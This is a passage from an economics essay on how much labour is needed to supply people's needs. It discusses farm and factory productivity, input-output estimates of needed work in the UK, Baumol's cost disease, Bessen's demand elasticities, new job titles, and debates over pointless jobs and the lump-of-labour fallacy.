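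Growing the cotton remained labour-intensive for much longer. As late as 1945, according to Bellis's timeline, 100 pounds of cotton fibre took 42 hours of farm work, with mules pulling the plough and people hoeing and picking by hand. Mechanical pickers and weedkillers reduced the labour to 5 hours by 1965, and Farm Equipment gives 2 to 3 hours for 1975.

Sewing has been hard to automate because cloth is limp and shifts under the needle, and a person still guides most seams through a sewing machine. The ILO estimated in 2020 that Asia and the Pacific had 65 million garment workers, about three-quarters of the world's total, which implies some 87 million worldwide. If they work 48 hours a week for 50 weeks, making clothes takes around 27 hours a year for each person on Earth, not counting the work of cotton farmers and shop staff. The working hours are a guess, but the result suggests that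 clothing a person may now take more work than growing an American's food.

### Factories and robots

Manufacturing has changed in the same direction as farming, but less. American factories employed 19.5 million people at their peak in 1979 and fewer than 13 million in 2025, while the Federal Reserve's index of factory output roughly doubled. Taken at face value, these figures mean that each worker makes about three times as much. The economist Susan Houseman cautioned in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018) that much of the growth in measured output comes from computers and electronics, because statisticians count a faster chip as more output. Production grew much less in most other industries, and imports replaced some of it. An American household that buys a Chinese washing machine depends on factory labour that the American employment figures leave out.

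But China now shows the same pattern. Its statistics bureau reports that employment in industry and construction peaked at about 232 million in 2012 and had fallen to around 215 million by 2023, while industrial output grew by well over half. China is also the largest user of industrial robots, which the industry defines as programmable arms and similar machines that move in at least three directions. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million working worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, after factories had installed more than 600,000. About 2 million are in Chinese factories, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). That is about one robot for every fifty manufacturing workers, based on the roughly 105 million found by China's 2018 economic census.

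A few plants are much more automated. Since 2001, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run production lines on which robots build other robots, and it says the lines can run for weeks without anyone present. In 2024 the phone company Xiaomi opened a plant in Beijing that it says runs day and night and can make 10 million handsets a year with almost no one on the line. In a 2012 report for the *New York Times*, John Markoff described a less extreme case, a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms worked alongside several dozen people per shift, about a tenth as many people as at a sister plant in China.

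These examples show that one stage of production can run almost unstaffed, but assembly was already a small part of the labour in a phone. Automating it does not much change the number of miners, chip makers, engineers, maintenance crews, lorry drivers and sales staff. Factories of this kind also suit products that sell in millions without changing, because somebody has to rebuild the line for each new design.

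### What a labourer's pay would buy

To work out how many hours of labour it took to produce a good, economists need production records, which do not exist for most goods and most of history. Without them, economists use wages and prices to calculate how long someone had to work to buy the good. This measure reflects the labour of everyone along the supply chain, but also rents, profits and taxes, and it varies with the buyer's wage.

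William Nordhaus used this method for light in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He measured the output of lamps directly, including an antique oil lamp that he filled with sesame oil. He then calculated how long someone earning the going wage had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a 75-watt filament bulb gives off in an hour. It took more than 41 hours in Babylon around 1750 BC, about 5.4 hours with tallow candles in 1800, and 0.00012 hours, less than half a second, with a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992.

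The labour needed for a given amount of light fell about eightfold in three and a half thousand years and then about 45,000-fold in two centuries. Light is an extreme case because each new source replaced the last entirely and got more out of its fuel, whereas nobody has found a way to make a loaf of bread with a thousandth of the flour.

For basic goods in general, the standard yardstick is the economic historian Robert Allen's subsistence ratio. Allen set out a "bare-bones" basket for one man for a year. The version for northern Europe has 155 kg of oats, 20 kg of beans or peas, 5 kg of meat, 3 kg of butter, three metres of cloth, and a little soap, lamp oil, candles and fuel. It provides about 1,940 kilocalories a day. Elsewhere he replaced the oats with whichever grain was cheapest, such as sorghum in Beijing. A family of two adults and two children counts as three baskets, with 5% on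 top for rent, and the labourer works 250 days a year:

> subsistence ratio = (daily wage × 250) ÷ (3 baskets × 1.05)

At a ratio of one, the family can just buy the basket if the man has work all year. In the fifteenth century, after plague had made workers scarce, labourers in much of western Europe earned three or four times the cost of the basket. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Allen found that by the eighteenth century the ratio was still around four in London and Amsterdam but had dropped to little more than one in Florence and Vienna. Delhi and Beijing were also close to one. A London labourer could earn a year's bare subsistence for his family in about 63 days, while one in Beijing needed most of the year.

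The ratio does not show that a quarter of London's workers could have supplied the rest. London's high wages reflected its trade, its cheap coal and what its employers could sell abroad, and the oats came from farmers who earned less. The ratio is better evidence about places where a full year's wage bought only the basket. An ordinary family there had hardly any labour to spare beyond what it needed to survive.

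Historians have disputed Allen's London numbers in particular. Judy Stephenson, in *'Real' Wages?* (2018), found that they come from account books recording what building contractors charged, and that the men received 20 to 30% less, which would lower a ratio of four to about three. Jane Humphries (2013) objected that many families had more than two children and that the basket holds too little food for heavy labour. Both corrections lower London's ratio, but neither closes the gap with Beijing, where the same criticisms about family size and food would apply.

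### What is possible and what is in use

Today's gap between farms in rich and poor countries is wider than any that Allen measured between cities. Diego Restuccia, Dennis Tao Yang and Xiaodong Zhu, in *Agriculture and Aggregate Productivity* (2008), compared the richest 5% of countries with the poorest 5% in 1985. Output per worker in the richest countries was about 78 times higher in farming, but only about five times higher in the rest of the economy. Prices could distort this comparison, so Douglas Gollin, David Lagakos and Michael Waugh (2014) repeated it with physical quantities of maize, rice and wheat, and found differences nearly as large.

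Soil and climate explain little of the gap in crop yields between rich and poor countries. Adamopoulos and Restuccia (2022) used maps of growing conditions to estimate what each plot of land could yield. They concluded that if farmers everywhere reached the potential yield of the crops they already grow in each place, the gap would shrink from more than 200% to less than 5%. Switching to crops better suited to the land would bring a further gain. Farmers in poor countries use less fertiliser, poorer seed and few machines. They also have much less land, as the average farm is 1.6 hectares in the poorest fifth of countries and 54 in the richest fifth (Adamopoulos and Restuccia 2014).

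Farm size affects how much labour farming takes more than how much food the land yields. China's wheat fields already yield nearly 6 tonnes per hectare, against about 3.6 in the United States, but American farmers each have far more land and the machines to work it. A combine harvester that saves thousands of hours on 800 hectares would stand idle almost all year on 1.6 hectares, unless neighbours share it, as many Chinese farmers now do by hiring travelling harvest crews. Bringing the rest of the world to American hours per tonne would therefore take few new inventions, but it would require merging many small farms and finding other work for most of the 900 million people now in agriculture.

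## What share of the workforce could meet everyone's needs today?

Hours per bushel or per pound of yarn cover only one stage of making one product, so testing the supply claim requires adding up the labour footprint of everything on a list of needs. McElroy and O'Neill did this for the United Kingdom in a study published in *Global Environmental Change* in July 2025. Expressed as a working week, the labour came to 17.5 hours for the leaner of their two lists, 45.5 for the fuller one, and 64.7 for what UK residents actually consumed in 2019. The last figure is far longer than the average British worker's week because people abroad do more than half of the work.

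### From a list of needs to hours of work

The method, input–output analysis, starts with a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. McElroy and O'Neill used the EXIOBASE database, which covers 44 countries and five wider regions and sorts their output into 200 kinds of product. Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives the inputs that go into one euro's worth of its product.

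In an invented economy with one bakery and one farm, the bakery buys €40 of grain for every €100 of bread, and the farm sows €20 of its own grain for every €100 it harvests. Supplying households with €100 of bread takes €40 of grain, another €8 as seed for that grain, €1.60 as seed for the seed, and so on, for a total of €50 of grain. If the bakery uses 3 hours of labour per €100 of output and the farm uses 10, the bread takes 3 hours of baking and 5 of farming, so counting only the bakers would miss five of the eight hours.

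With thousands of industries, a computer does the same sum using matrices:

> hours = q × (I − A)⁻¹ × y

Here y is the spending on each product in the basket, A is the table of recipes, I is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number one), and q is the hours worked per euro of output in each industry. The middle term equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on. These terms represent the grain, the seed, the seed for the seed, and every later round.

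This formula measures the basket in money, so McElroy and O'Neill converted each list into yearly spending in thirteen categories, such as groceries, housing and health care. They then scaled the UK's 2019 spending in each category to match. A euro spent on clothes sewn in a low-wage country pays for many more hours of work than a euro spent on a British accountant, so the hours depend on prices and wages as well as on how people make things.

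Finally, after allowing for holidays and years without paid work, McElroy and O'Neill spread the hours over about 34 million people, each working 46.6 weeks a year. That is roughly half the population and close to the real British workforce, so their weekly hours can be converted into shares of the workforce. For example, 17.5 hours a week from every worker is as much work as 35 hours a week from half of them.

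| | Decent living list | Good life list | Actual UK consumption, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per worker per week | 17.5 | 45.5 | 64.7 |
| Share of the workforce needed at 35 hours a week | 50% | 130% | 185% |
| Hours of work a year behind each resident | about 420 | about 1,080 | about 1,540 |

### What the two lists buy

The decent living standard comes from Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min, who in 2018 published a list of material conditions that they thought people in any country need for wellbeing. McElroy and O'Neill followed the list closely, so besides lacking furniture and police, the country in their scenario has no parliament and no money to repair its buildings and machines. Its health care spending is 13% of the UK's current level. About a third of the hours worked are highly skilled, but nine years of schooling could not train the doctors and engineers the country relies on.

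The good life list combines the minimum income standard of the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, with the public services and upkeep that McElroy and O'Neill added. The charity's standard includes a car, a meal out about four times a year and a week's holiday in the UK for a family. The additions leave out defence but include all present spending on education. They include only 70% of present health spending because studies have repeatedly found that 20 to 40% of it is wasted.

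| | Hours per worker per week |
|---|---|
| **Decent living list** | **17.5** |
| Recreation, paid care, and upkeep of buildings and machines | + 18.5 |
| Fuller health care, education and public administration | + about 7.6 |
| Larger homes, furniture, computers and the rest | + about 1.9 |
| **Good life list** | **45.5** |
| More recreation, including meals out and holidays | + 8.6 |
| More transport | + 3.9 |
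| Everything else | + 6.6 |
| **Actual consumption** (the parts do not quite add up because of rounding) | **64.7** |

Upkeep and services account for most of the difference between the two lists. Larger homes, furniture and computers add less than two hours a week. McElroy and O'Neill regard the leaner list as unrealistic. When they add only government, public safety, universities, child care, insurance and upkeep to it, the required work week rises from 17.5 to 36.7 hours, which would occupy the whole workforce full time.

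They also converted Popper-Lynkeus's 1912 plan into their units and got a 12-hour week. A century of rising productivity has not lowered the estimate, mainly because his list left out modern health care, computers, appliances and transport. The estimates are also sensitive to the researchers' choices. A 2024 draft of the study put the three workweeks at 26, 53 and 68 hours, and revision alone cut the lowest figure by a third.

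### Other countries' hours

McElroy and O'Neill found that 54% of the labour in British consumption comes from abroad, a little less than the older estimate they quote. China and India import far less labour, with India importing only 3% of its total. McElroy (2025) concludes in *Degrowth is more than just consuming less* that unequal exchange between countries makes the British standard of living possible.

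Other rich countries are in much the same position. Hickel, Hanbury Lemos and Barbour (2024), in *Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy*, applied input–output analysis to thirty of them together, using an earlier release of the same database. In 2021 these countries imported goods and services that had taken 906 billion hours of work in the rest of the world, and exported goods and services that had taken only 80 billion hours in return. The difference, 826 billion hours, was 46% of all the labour they consumed. That is about 1,500 hours for each worker in the rich countries, who averaged 1,770 hours of work.

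Hickel and colleagues call this appropriation. They found that workers in poorer countries earned 87 to 95% less than workers of the same skill level in rich ones, and they blame the power of rich states and large firms to hold down wages and prices. They concede that an hour of work in a poor country often produces less, which may explain some of the imbalance. But they argue that export factories mostly use modern equipment, and that firms move production abroad because labour there is cheaper per unit of output as well as per hour.

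They add that where export producers do use old methods, it is often because wages are too low to make machines worth buying. This matters for the supply claim even if the rest of the argument is wrong. If machines are missing because labour is cheap, people now work more hours to supply rich countries than those goods require.

Foreign workers supplied 95% of the labour in the manufactured goods that Norwegians consumed in 2022, according to research by Lukas Godé at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences, which Lambrou reports in *If rich countries work less, who picks up the slack?* But Godé also found that German productivity gains between 1995 and 2020 did not come from relying more on workers in foreign supply chains. So at least some of the growth in output per hour in rich countries is real, and could have become free time.

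### What better methods would save

McElroy and O'Neill estimate how much work the lists would take if people went on producing everything as they did in 2019, in the same countries and with the same tools. The supply claim is usually about what the best available methods could do, and for farming the difference is large, because output per farm worker is much higher in rich countries.

Farm work makes up 29% of the hours behind the decent living list, or about 5.1 hours a week. That is around 120 hours a year for each resident. A rough estimate of what the same food and fibre would take with American methods needs four assumptions:

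1. American farms use at most 16 hours of labour a year per American.
2. That figure has to double, to 32 hours, to cover the fruit, vegetables, coffee and other crops that Americans import or that machines handle badly.
3. Suppliers of machinery, fuel and chemicals add six hours for every ten on the farm, as they do in the United States, which brings the total to 51 hours. This is cautious, since the original estimate already counts some supplier labour elsewhere.
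4. Enough land and capital are available to farm this way everywhere, and the people who leave farming can do the other work on the list.

Fifty-one hours a year per resident is a little over 2 hours a week per worker, so the change cuts the decent living week by about 3 hours, from 17.5 to about 14.5. The share of the workforce needed falls from 50% to about 41%. The good life list includes roughly 6 hours of farm work, so its week falls from 45.5 hours to between 41 and 42.

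Running farms without workers would save only 5 to 7 hours a week on either list. Services take 27 to 30 hours a week, or 60 to 65% of the hours needed for the good life list. Even if farms and factories both needed no workers, those services would still require around 80% of the workforce at 35 hours a week. The best-known evidence for the claim that a few workers could supply everyone therefore concerns the work that takes the fewest hours on the good life list.

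Upkeep is a more promising source of savings. Judging by spending, it accounts for about 13 of the 18.5 hours that upkeep, recreation and paid care add to the leaner list. McElroy and O'Neill assume that the country keeps replacing all its present buildings and machines, although in their good life scenario other spending falls to 57% of its present level. A country that consumed so much less would need fewer offices, hotels and shopping centres. If its buildings and machines shrank in the same proportion, it would save 5 or 6 hours a week. That is an upper limit, because it would still need its schools and hospitals. Together with the farm savings, the full 5 or 6 hours would bring the good life list down to about 36 hours, roughly an ordinary full-time week for everyone in the workforce.

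Other gaps in the method could make its estimate too high or too low. Because it scales whole industries up or down, it still counts any pointless work inside them, and the anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that modern economies contain a great deal of it. The study also leaves out unpaid work. Its good life budget includes only a fifth of the child care in the Rowntree budgets, because few children have parents who all work full time. If every adult took a full-time job to supply the list, more child care would have to be paid for, and the total would go up.

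### Essential workers in 2020

In the spring of 2020, governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of Covid-19 and listed the workers who had to keep working. The Office for National Statistics (2020) estimated that 10.6 million people, or 33% of those in work in the UK, had been in such jobs the year before, nearly a third of them in health and social care. The International Labour Organization (2023) later estimated the share at 34% in high-income countries and 52% across 90 countries, where many more people farm. The British figure is easy to mistake for the share of workers a country really needs.

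The share depends on who drew up the list of essential workers and why. The British government used its list to decide whose children could keep attending school, and included some bank staff, journalists and clergy. American federal guidance was much broader, and the economists Francine Blau, Josefine Koebe and Pamela Meyerhofer (2020) found that it covered around 70% of American workers.

A country could manage with fewer people than the lists of essential workers included, because the lists covered whole occupations. Supermarket workers counted as essential even when they were stacking wine and crisps, and lorry drivers counted whatever they carried. Many people in essential industries were also supplying foreign customers.

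Yet a third of the workforce could not have kept Britain going for long. As in Russell's wartime example, the country got by partly by putting things off. Hospitals postponed operations, dentists closed, and people wore the clothes and drove the cars they already owned. Parents taught their children at home without pay. Container ships still brought goods made by foreign workers, who were not on the British list. Millions of British workers off the list also kept working, often from home, running payrolls, software and insurance that the essential third relied on. About 21 million workers were off the list, but the government's furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of employees whom firms had sent home, covered at most 8.9 million jobs at a time.

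### A lower and an upper estimate for Britain

The share can also be estimated from the number of jobs in each British industry. The table uses rounded Office for National Statistics figures for late 2019. In the lower estimate, jobs in each group of industries fall by the same proportion as spending on its products would under the decent living list. The upper estimate does the same with the good life list, but keeps health and social care at their present size because nobody has shown how to cut a third of the cost without harming patients. Business services, such as accounting, software, cleaning and security, mostly serve other employers, so they shrink in line with everything else.

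| UK jobs, late 2019 (millions) | All jobs | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms, factories, energy, water, shops and transport | 10.3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Health and social care | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Education | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Public administration and defence | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Construction | 2.3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Hotels, restaurants, arts and personal services | 4.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
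| Business services | 9.5 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| **Total** | **35.5** | **10.2** | **24.2** |
| **Share of all jobs** | | **29%** | **68%** |

The choice of list hardly affects food, goods, power and transport, which take 5 million jobs in one column and 6 million in the other. Health care affects the total most. Raising it from 13% of its present size to 100% adds 3.9 million jobs directly and 1.4 million in the business services that support them, together equal to 15% of all British jobs. Upkeep adds 2.8 million, counted the same way, and the schooling and universities missing from the leaner list add 1.8 million.

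These shares are based on the assumption that staff numbers rise and fall in proportion to spending, which is only roughly true. A power grid, for example, needs almost as many engineers at half the load. They are also based on current jobs, many of them part-time, so fewer people could do the same work if they worked longer hours.

Imports matter even more than health care. The table leaves out the people abroad who make Britain's clothes, phones and much of its food, but it includes the British workers who produce exports, which roughly pay for imports. As long as foreigners will exchange many hours of their work for one hour of a British banker's or engineer's, Britain needs only the workers in the table. McElroy and O'Neill count the foreign hours too, which raises the answer for very similar lists to 50% and 130% of the workforce. If Britain made everything itself, the share would probably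 be somewhere in between, because Britain would use more machines than its present suppliers do but would still need people to sew clothes.

The fairest test of whether some workers could supply everyone is a global one, because the world cannot import labour. In McElroy and O'Neill's units, people worldwide now work an average of 37.7 hours a week. Supplying everyone with the decent living list would take 46% of those hours, while the good life list would take a fifth more hours than people work now.

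The 46% also depends on the whole world having supply chains as productive as the ones that serve Britain. India's consumption already takes 31.7 hours of work a week, nearly twice what the decent living list would take. Yet Indians use only about half the energy per person that the list would require, and many lack things on it.

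## If so few people grow food and make goods, why do the others have jobs?

Farms and factories employ roughly one American worker in ten, yet unemployment is only about 4%. Most of the others work in services such as health care, teaching, retail and office work. Autor and Salomons, in *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?*, list three ways an economy can replace the jobs that machines remove. An industry whose costs fall may sell so much more that it needs extra staff, people with higher incomes want new things, and workers move from fast-improving industries to slow-improving ones.

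### Richer households buy other things

The German statistician Ernst Engel found in 1857 that richer families spend a smaller share of their budgets on food. According to Bessen's *AI and Jobs* (2018), the economist Colin Clark argued in 1940 that the same holds for clothing and housing. People spend more on these necessities as they get richer, but their spending rises more slowly than their income.

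Suppose a family has an income of 100 and spends 60 of it on food. Its income then doubles and its food spending rises by half, to 90. Food's share of the budget falls from 60% to 45%, and the money left for everything else grows from 40 to 110. Farm employment falls even faster than food's share of spending, because each farmer also produces more.

The extra money creates jobs only if the things it buys take human work, and much of it has gone to services.

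### Baumol's cost disease

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the American economist William Baumol explained why services go on needing so many people. He divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it rises only occasionally. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how much labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting the hours. In teaching, the labour is what the customer is paying for, and parents object when classes grow to fifty. A half-hour horn quintet takes its five players a combined two and a half hours of work, and audiences would not welcome a faster performance.

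An invented economy with 100 workers shows what follows. People consume goods and services one for one, each unit takes one worker a year, and 50 people work in each sector. Then a new machine lets each goods worker make ten units. If 50 people stayed in the factories, they would make 500 units of goods to go with 50 of services, which nobody wants. To keep the two in step, ten times the number of goods workers must equal the number of service workers:

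> goods workers = 100 ÷ (1 + units each goods worker makes)

With ten units each, that gives about 9 people making goods and 91 providing services.

| Units each goods worker makes | Goods workers | Service workers | Units of each consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |

Nine workers now supply everyone with goods, and all 100 have jobs. People also consume 82% more of both goods and services, although nobody has found a quicker way to provide services. The extra services all come from the 41 people who left the factories.

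However, services have become much more expensive relative to goods. Workers can change sectors, so schools have to pay about what factories pay. An hour of teaching still costs as much as the goods a worker makes in an hour, but a worker now makes ten times as many. Services have therefore gone from 50% of all spending to 91%. Economists call this rise in relative cost Baumol's cost disease. Growth also slows as fewer workers remain in the sector that improves. The first tenfold increase in goods productivity raised output by 82%, but a second would raise it by only 9%.

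Both the example and Baumol's model assume that everyone works. If people were content with 50 units of each, as before, 55 workers would be enough. Full employment at the old hours therefore depends on people wanting the extra services and being able to pay for them.

The split between sectors depends on the one-for-one assumption. Baumol also considered customers who always spend the same share of their income on each kind of product. In the example, 50 people would then stay in each sector, producing 500 units of goods and only 50 of services. Some services nearly disappear when they become expensive. Baumol's examples include large country houses with many staff, made-to-measure clothes and hand-worked furniture, and he expected amateurs to take over more theatre and music.

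Real economies fall somewhere between the two cases. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2006) examined American industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that those with slower productivity growth had faster price increases and slower output growth. These industries still took a growing share of the economy, which lowered overall productivity growth. Baumol thought a growing economy could afford more expensive health care and education because total income also grows. *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022) supports his predictions about prices but treats inequality as a complication. A family whose pay lags behind the average faces the higher prices without a matching rise in income.

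Services that improve slowly now may not always do so. Baumol accepted that recordings and broadcasts had already raised performers' productivity spectacularly. If AI made tutoring and medical advice almost free, as Bill Gates expects, those services would join the fast-improving sector. Suppose output per worker in services also rose tenfold in the example. The economy would go back to 50 workers in each sector, but each sector would make 500 units. Everyone would keep a full-time job only if people wanted that much.

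### Why a mechanising industry first gains jobs and then loses them

Baumol's argument fits the nineteenth-century evidence poorly. American cotton mills raised output per hour nearly thirtyfold, faster than farms did, so by the one-for-one example they would have lost workers. Instead they hired many more, because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Steel and car makers also added jobs for decades while their productivity rose rapidly. The economist Bessen, who studied all three industries, explains both the rise and the later fall in employment by how customers respond to lower prices.

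The number of workers an industry needs is the amount people buy divided by the amount each worker makes. Better machines raise output per worker, and if firms compete, prices fall in step. Economists measure the response of customers by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With incomes unchanged, this gives a simple rule for small changes:

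> % change in jobs = (elasticity − 1) × % change in output per worker

Mechanisation adds jobs in an industry when the elasticity is above one and removes them when it is below one. Bessen estimated the elasticity at the start and end of each industry's record.

| | Early elasticity | Jobs after a 1% rise in productivity | Late elasticity | Jobs after a 1% rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
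| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | +1.1% | 0.02 (1995) | −1.0% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +2.5% | 0.16 (1982) | −0.8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +5.8% | 0.15 (2007) | −0.9% |

The elasticity falls because people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth is very expensive, a family buys a first set of clothes and little other cloth. As the price drops, spare shirts and then curtains become worth buying, and sales climb steeply. Eventually the family has cloth for nearly every use it cares about, and a further price cut hardly raises sales. Russell's pin-makers were at this last stage, because pins were already so cheap that a lower price would not sell many more.

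Industries can lose jobs as dramatically as they gain them. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Employment in the steel industry fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports account for part of the decline, especially in textiles after 1995, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

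Bessen's model closely matches the records of all three industries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many curves fit a series that rises and then flattens, and the model leaves out competing products and the business cycle. But the basic point doesn't depend on the model, because cloth consumption grew faster than productivity for a century and later did not.

AI's effect on jobs therefore depends on how much more people would buy of whatever it makes cheaper. Bessen gives the example of software that searches legal documents for evidence, which spread while the number of paralegals grew. He also found that, of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only lift operator had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Machines had taken over parts of the other jobs.

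Bessen limited his argument to the ten or twenty years after 2018. After that, he thought, demand for financial and health services might also become saturated, and AI might completely replace workers in many more occupations. Higher demand for a service does not create jobs in it if AI does all the work. Even in the nearer term, Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, expected workers to have to make disruptive moves into other industries and learn new skills.

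### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Many of the people who no longer weave cloth do work that their grandparents would not have recognised. New tasks are central to Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of automation, but economists had few direct measurements of them. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measures them with the reference books that the US Census Bureau uses to sort people's descriptions of their own jobs.

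When census staff repeatedly see a job title that fits nothing in the census index of job titles, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018, each with tens of thousands of titles, and excluded changes that were only new wording, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed. The new titles included airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000, and both wind turbine technician and sommelier in 2010.

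Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. The Census Bureau does not count the people with each title, so they assumed that if, say, 40 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, 40% of its workers had them. When they checked this method against detailed records from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more workers with those titles, but the number rose less than one for one. The 60% figure is therefore approximate.

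A new job title also does not always mean a new activity. Waiters knew about wine before 2010, and people painted nails before "fingernail technician" appeared in 2000. Often a small speciality had become common enough to be counted, or an old trade had taken on new work, as when electricians began fitting solar panels.

To see where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. A patent could count as automation, augmentation or both. It counted as automation if it resembled the tasks workers carried out, as a patent for a mail-sorting machine did for postal workers. It counted as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, because it could then make the occupation's services better or more varied. For example, a patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for nail technicians.

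New job titles appeared mostly in occupations with many augmentation patents, while automation patents did not predict them. Employment grew in occupations with more augmentation patents and shrank in those with more automation patents. Since inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing, the researchers also used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to isolate the effect of technology, and found the same pattern. Demand also mattered, with fewer new titles in occupations that lost sales to Chinese imports and more where a changing population raised demand.

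Before 1980, much new work was in factories and offices at middling pay. Since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid personal and health services. Autor and colleagues also found signs that automation now reduces demand for labour more than it did between 1940 and 1980, while augmentation increases it no more than before. They warn that their measures are too rough to settle this. New work has kept appearing for eight decades, but it does not necessarily go to the people who lose the old work, and it may not pay as well.

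### Are many of the new jobs pointless?

In his 2013 essay *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs*, David Graeber argued that technology had made Keynes's fifteen-hour week possible, but that societies had created pointless work instead. His 2018 book defined such a job as one so useless or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it. He blamed a system he called managerial feudalism, in which rich firms and managers surround themselves with underlings to show their importance.

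Graeber held that workers are the best judges of whether their jobs are useful, so surveys can test his numbers. He relied on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, and on a Dutch poll in which 40% said the same. By adding jobs that support the pointless ones, he concluded that more than half of all work might be unnecessary. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, object that this counts some people twice. If workers are the best judges, a cleaner's own poll answer already shows whether cleaning a pointless office is useful.

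They also point out that a job can be useful to a customer or a neighbourhood without contributing to "the world". Their own test used a European survey that asked employees how often they felt they were doing useful work. *Socially Useless Jobs*, by Dur and van Lent, used an international survey with the statement "My job is useful to society", and *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, by the sociologist Simon Walo (2023), used an American survey.

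| Survey, all from 2015 | People asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | British workers | Job makes no meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| Walo | 1,811 Americans in work | Never or rarely feel useful to society | 19% |
| Dur and van Lent | More than 27,000 workers in 37 countries | Job is not useful to society | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues | Nearly 30,000 employees in 28 European countries | Rarely or never feel they do useful work | 4.8% |

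Part of the spread comes from the wording, and Dur and van Lent's 8% leaves out another 17% who neither agreed nor disagreed. But the share has not been rising quickly, contrary to what Graeber believed. In the European survey it fell from 7.2% in 2005 to 4.8% in 2015. In the international one it was 6% in 1989, 10% in 1997 and 6% in 2005, and it was higher during recessions. Dur and van Lent suggest that firms keep some staff in bad times without enough work for them.

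The studies disagree about which jobs feel pointless. In Europe, refuse workers (9.7%) and cleaners (8.1%) were far more likely to feel useless than business and administration professionals (1.9%), the opposite of what Graeber predicted. Soffia and colleagues think the cause is often bad management and little chance to use one's skills. Walo compared Americans whose work was equally routine, independent and well managed. The University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless* reports that those in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as the others to call their jobs socially useless. Poor conditions may therefore explain why a useful job such as cleaning feels pointless, while some office jobs feel pointless even under good conditions.

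None of these surveys measures whether a job is useful. A lobbyist may feel valuable while doing harm, and Dur and van Lent say they cannot tell how much labour is wasted. But Graeber's own standard was the worker's judgement, and by that standard about four-fifths of jobs still need one of the other explanations, even using the American figure.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Economists often accuse people who worry about machines of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every hour a machine takes over is lost to people. In the 100-worker economy, someone who made this mistake would see the machine replace 41 goods workers and conclude that 41 people must stay unemployed, overlooking the extra services that people can now afford.

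The phrase "lump of labor" probably goes back to David Schloss, a British writer on wages, according to Angry Bear's *LOMPIGHEID* (2018). In 1891 he used it for the idea that a man who works as hard as he can takes a job from somebody unemployed. Opponents of shorter working hours have since used it widely. Walker (2007), in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, doubts that the people accused of the fallacy held it, and finds the usual explanations of it contradictory. He argues that S. J. Chapman's older theory of working hours supports the view that shorter hours can create jobs, without assuming a fixed amount of work.

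The accusation also doesn't apply to people who are worried about their own trade. The American economist Robert Hoxie made this point in *Trade Unionism in the United States* (1917), in a passage that Angry Bear's *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017) reprints. He accepted that higher output benefits society as a whole in the long run, but wrote that for workers "there is no society as a whole". A weaver in 1958 who expected better looms to eliminate most weavers' jobs would have been right, whatever happened to employment elsewhere.

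Some now use this argument against the fear that AI will destroy jobs. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, published in May 2026 by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs many AI companies, argues that human wants are not fixed, so the fear rests on the fallacy that the amount of work is. This is a fair reply to anyone who makes that assumption. Fortune (2026) reports that the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz has also said that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without causing mass job losses. But for most of those years AI systems could do only narrow tasks, so that record is weak evidence about systems that can do most of a job.

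Unlimited wants also do not determine whether people or machines will do the work. The think tank RethinkX accepts that AI will create new jobs but expects machines to do those as well. Suppose the work to be done doubles from 100 units to 200, while the machines' share rises from half to four-fifths. People's work then falls from 50 units to 40. To keep people as busy as before, the total would have to reach 250.

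## When can machines leave workers as a whole worse off?

Better looms can ruin weavers while workers in general gain. It is harder to tell whether machines can also make workers as a whole poorer. The English economist David Ricardo changed his mind on this question in 1821, in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

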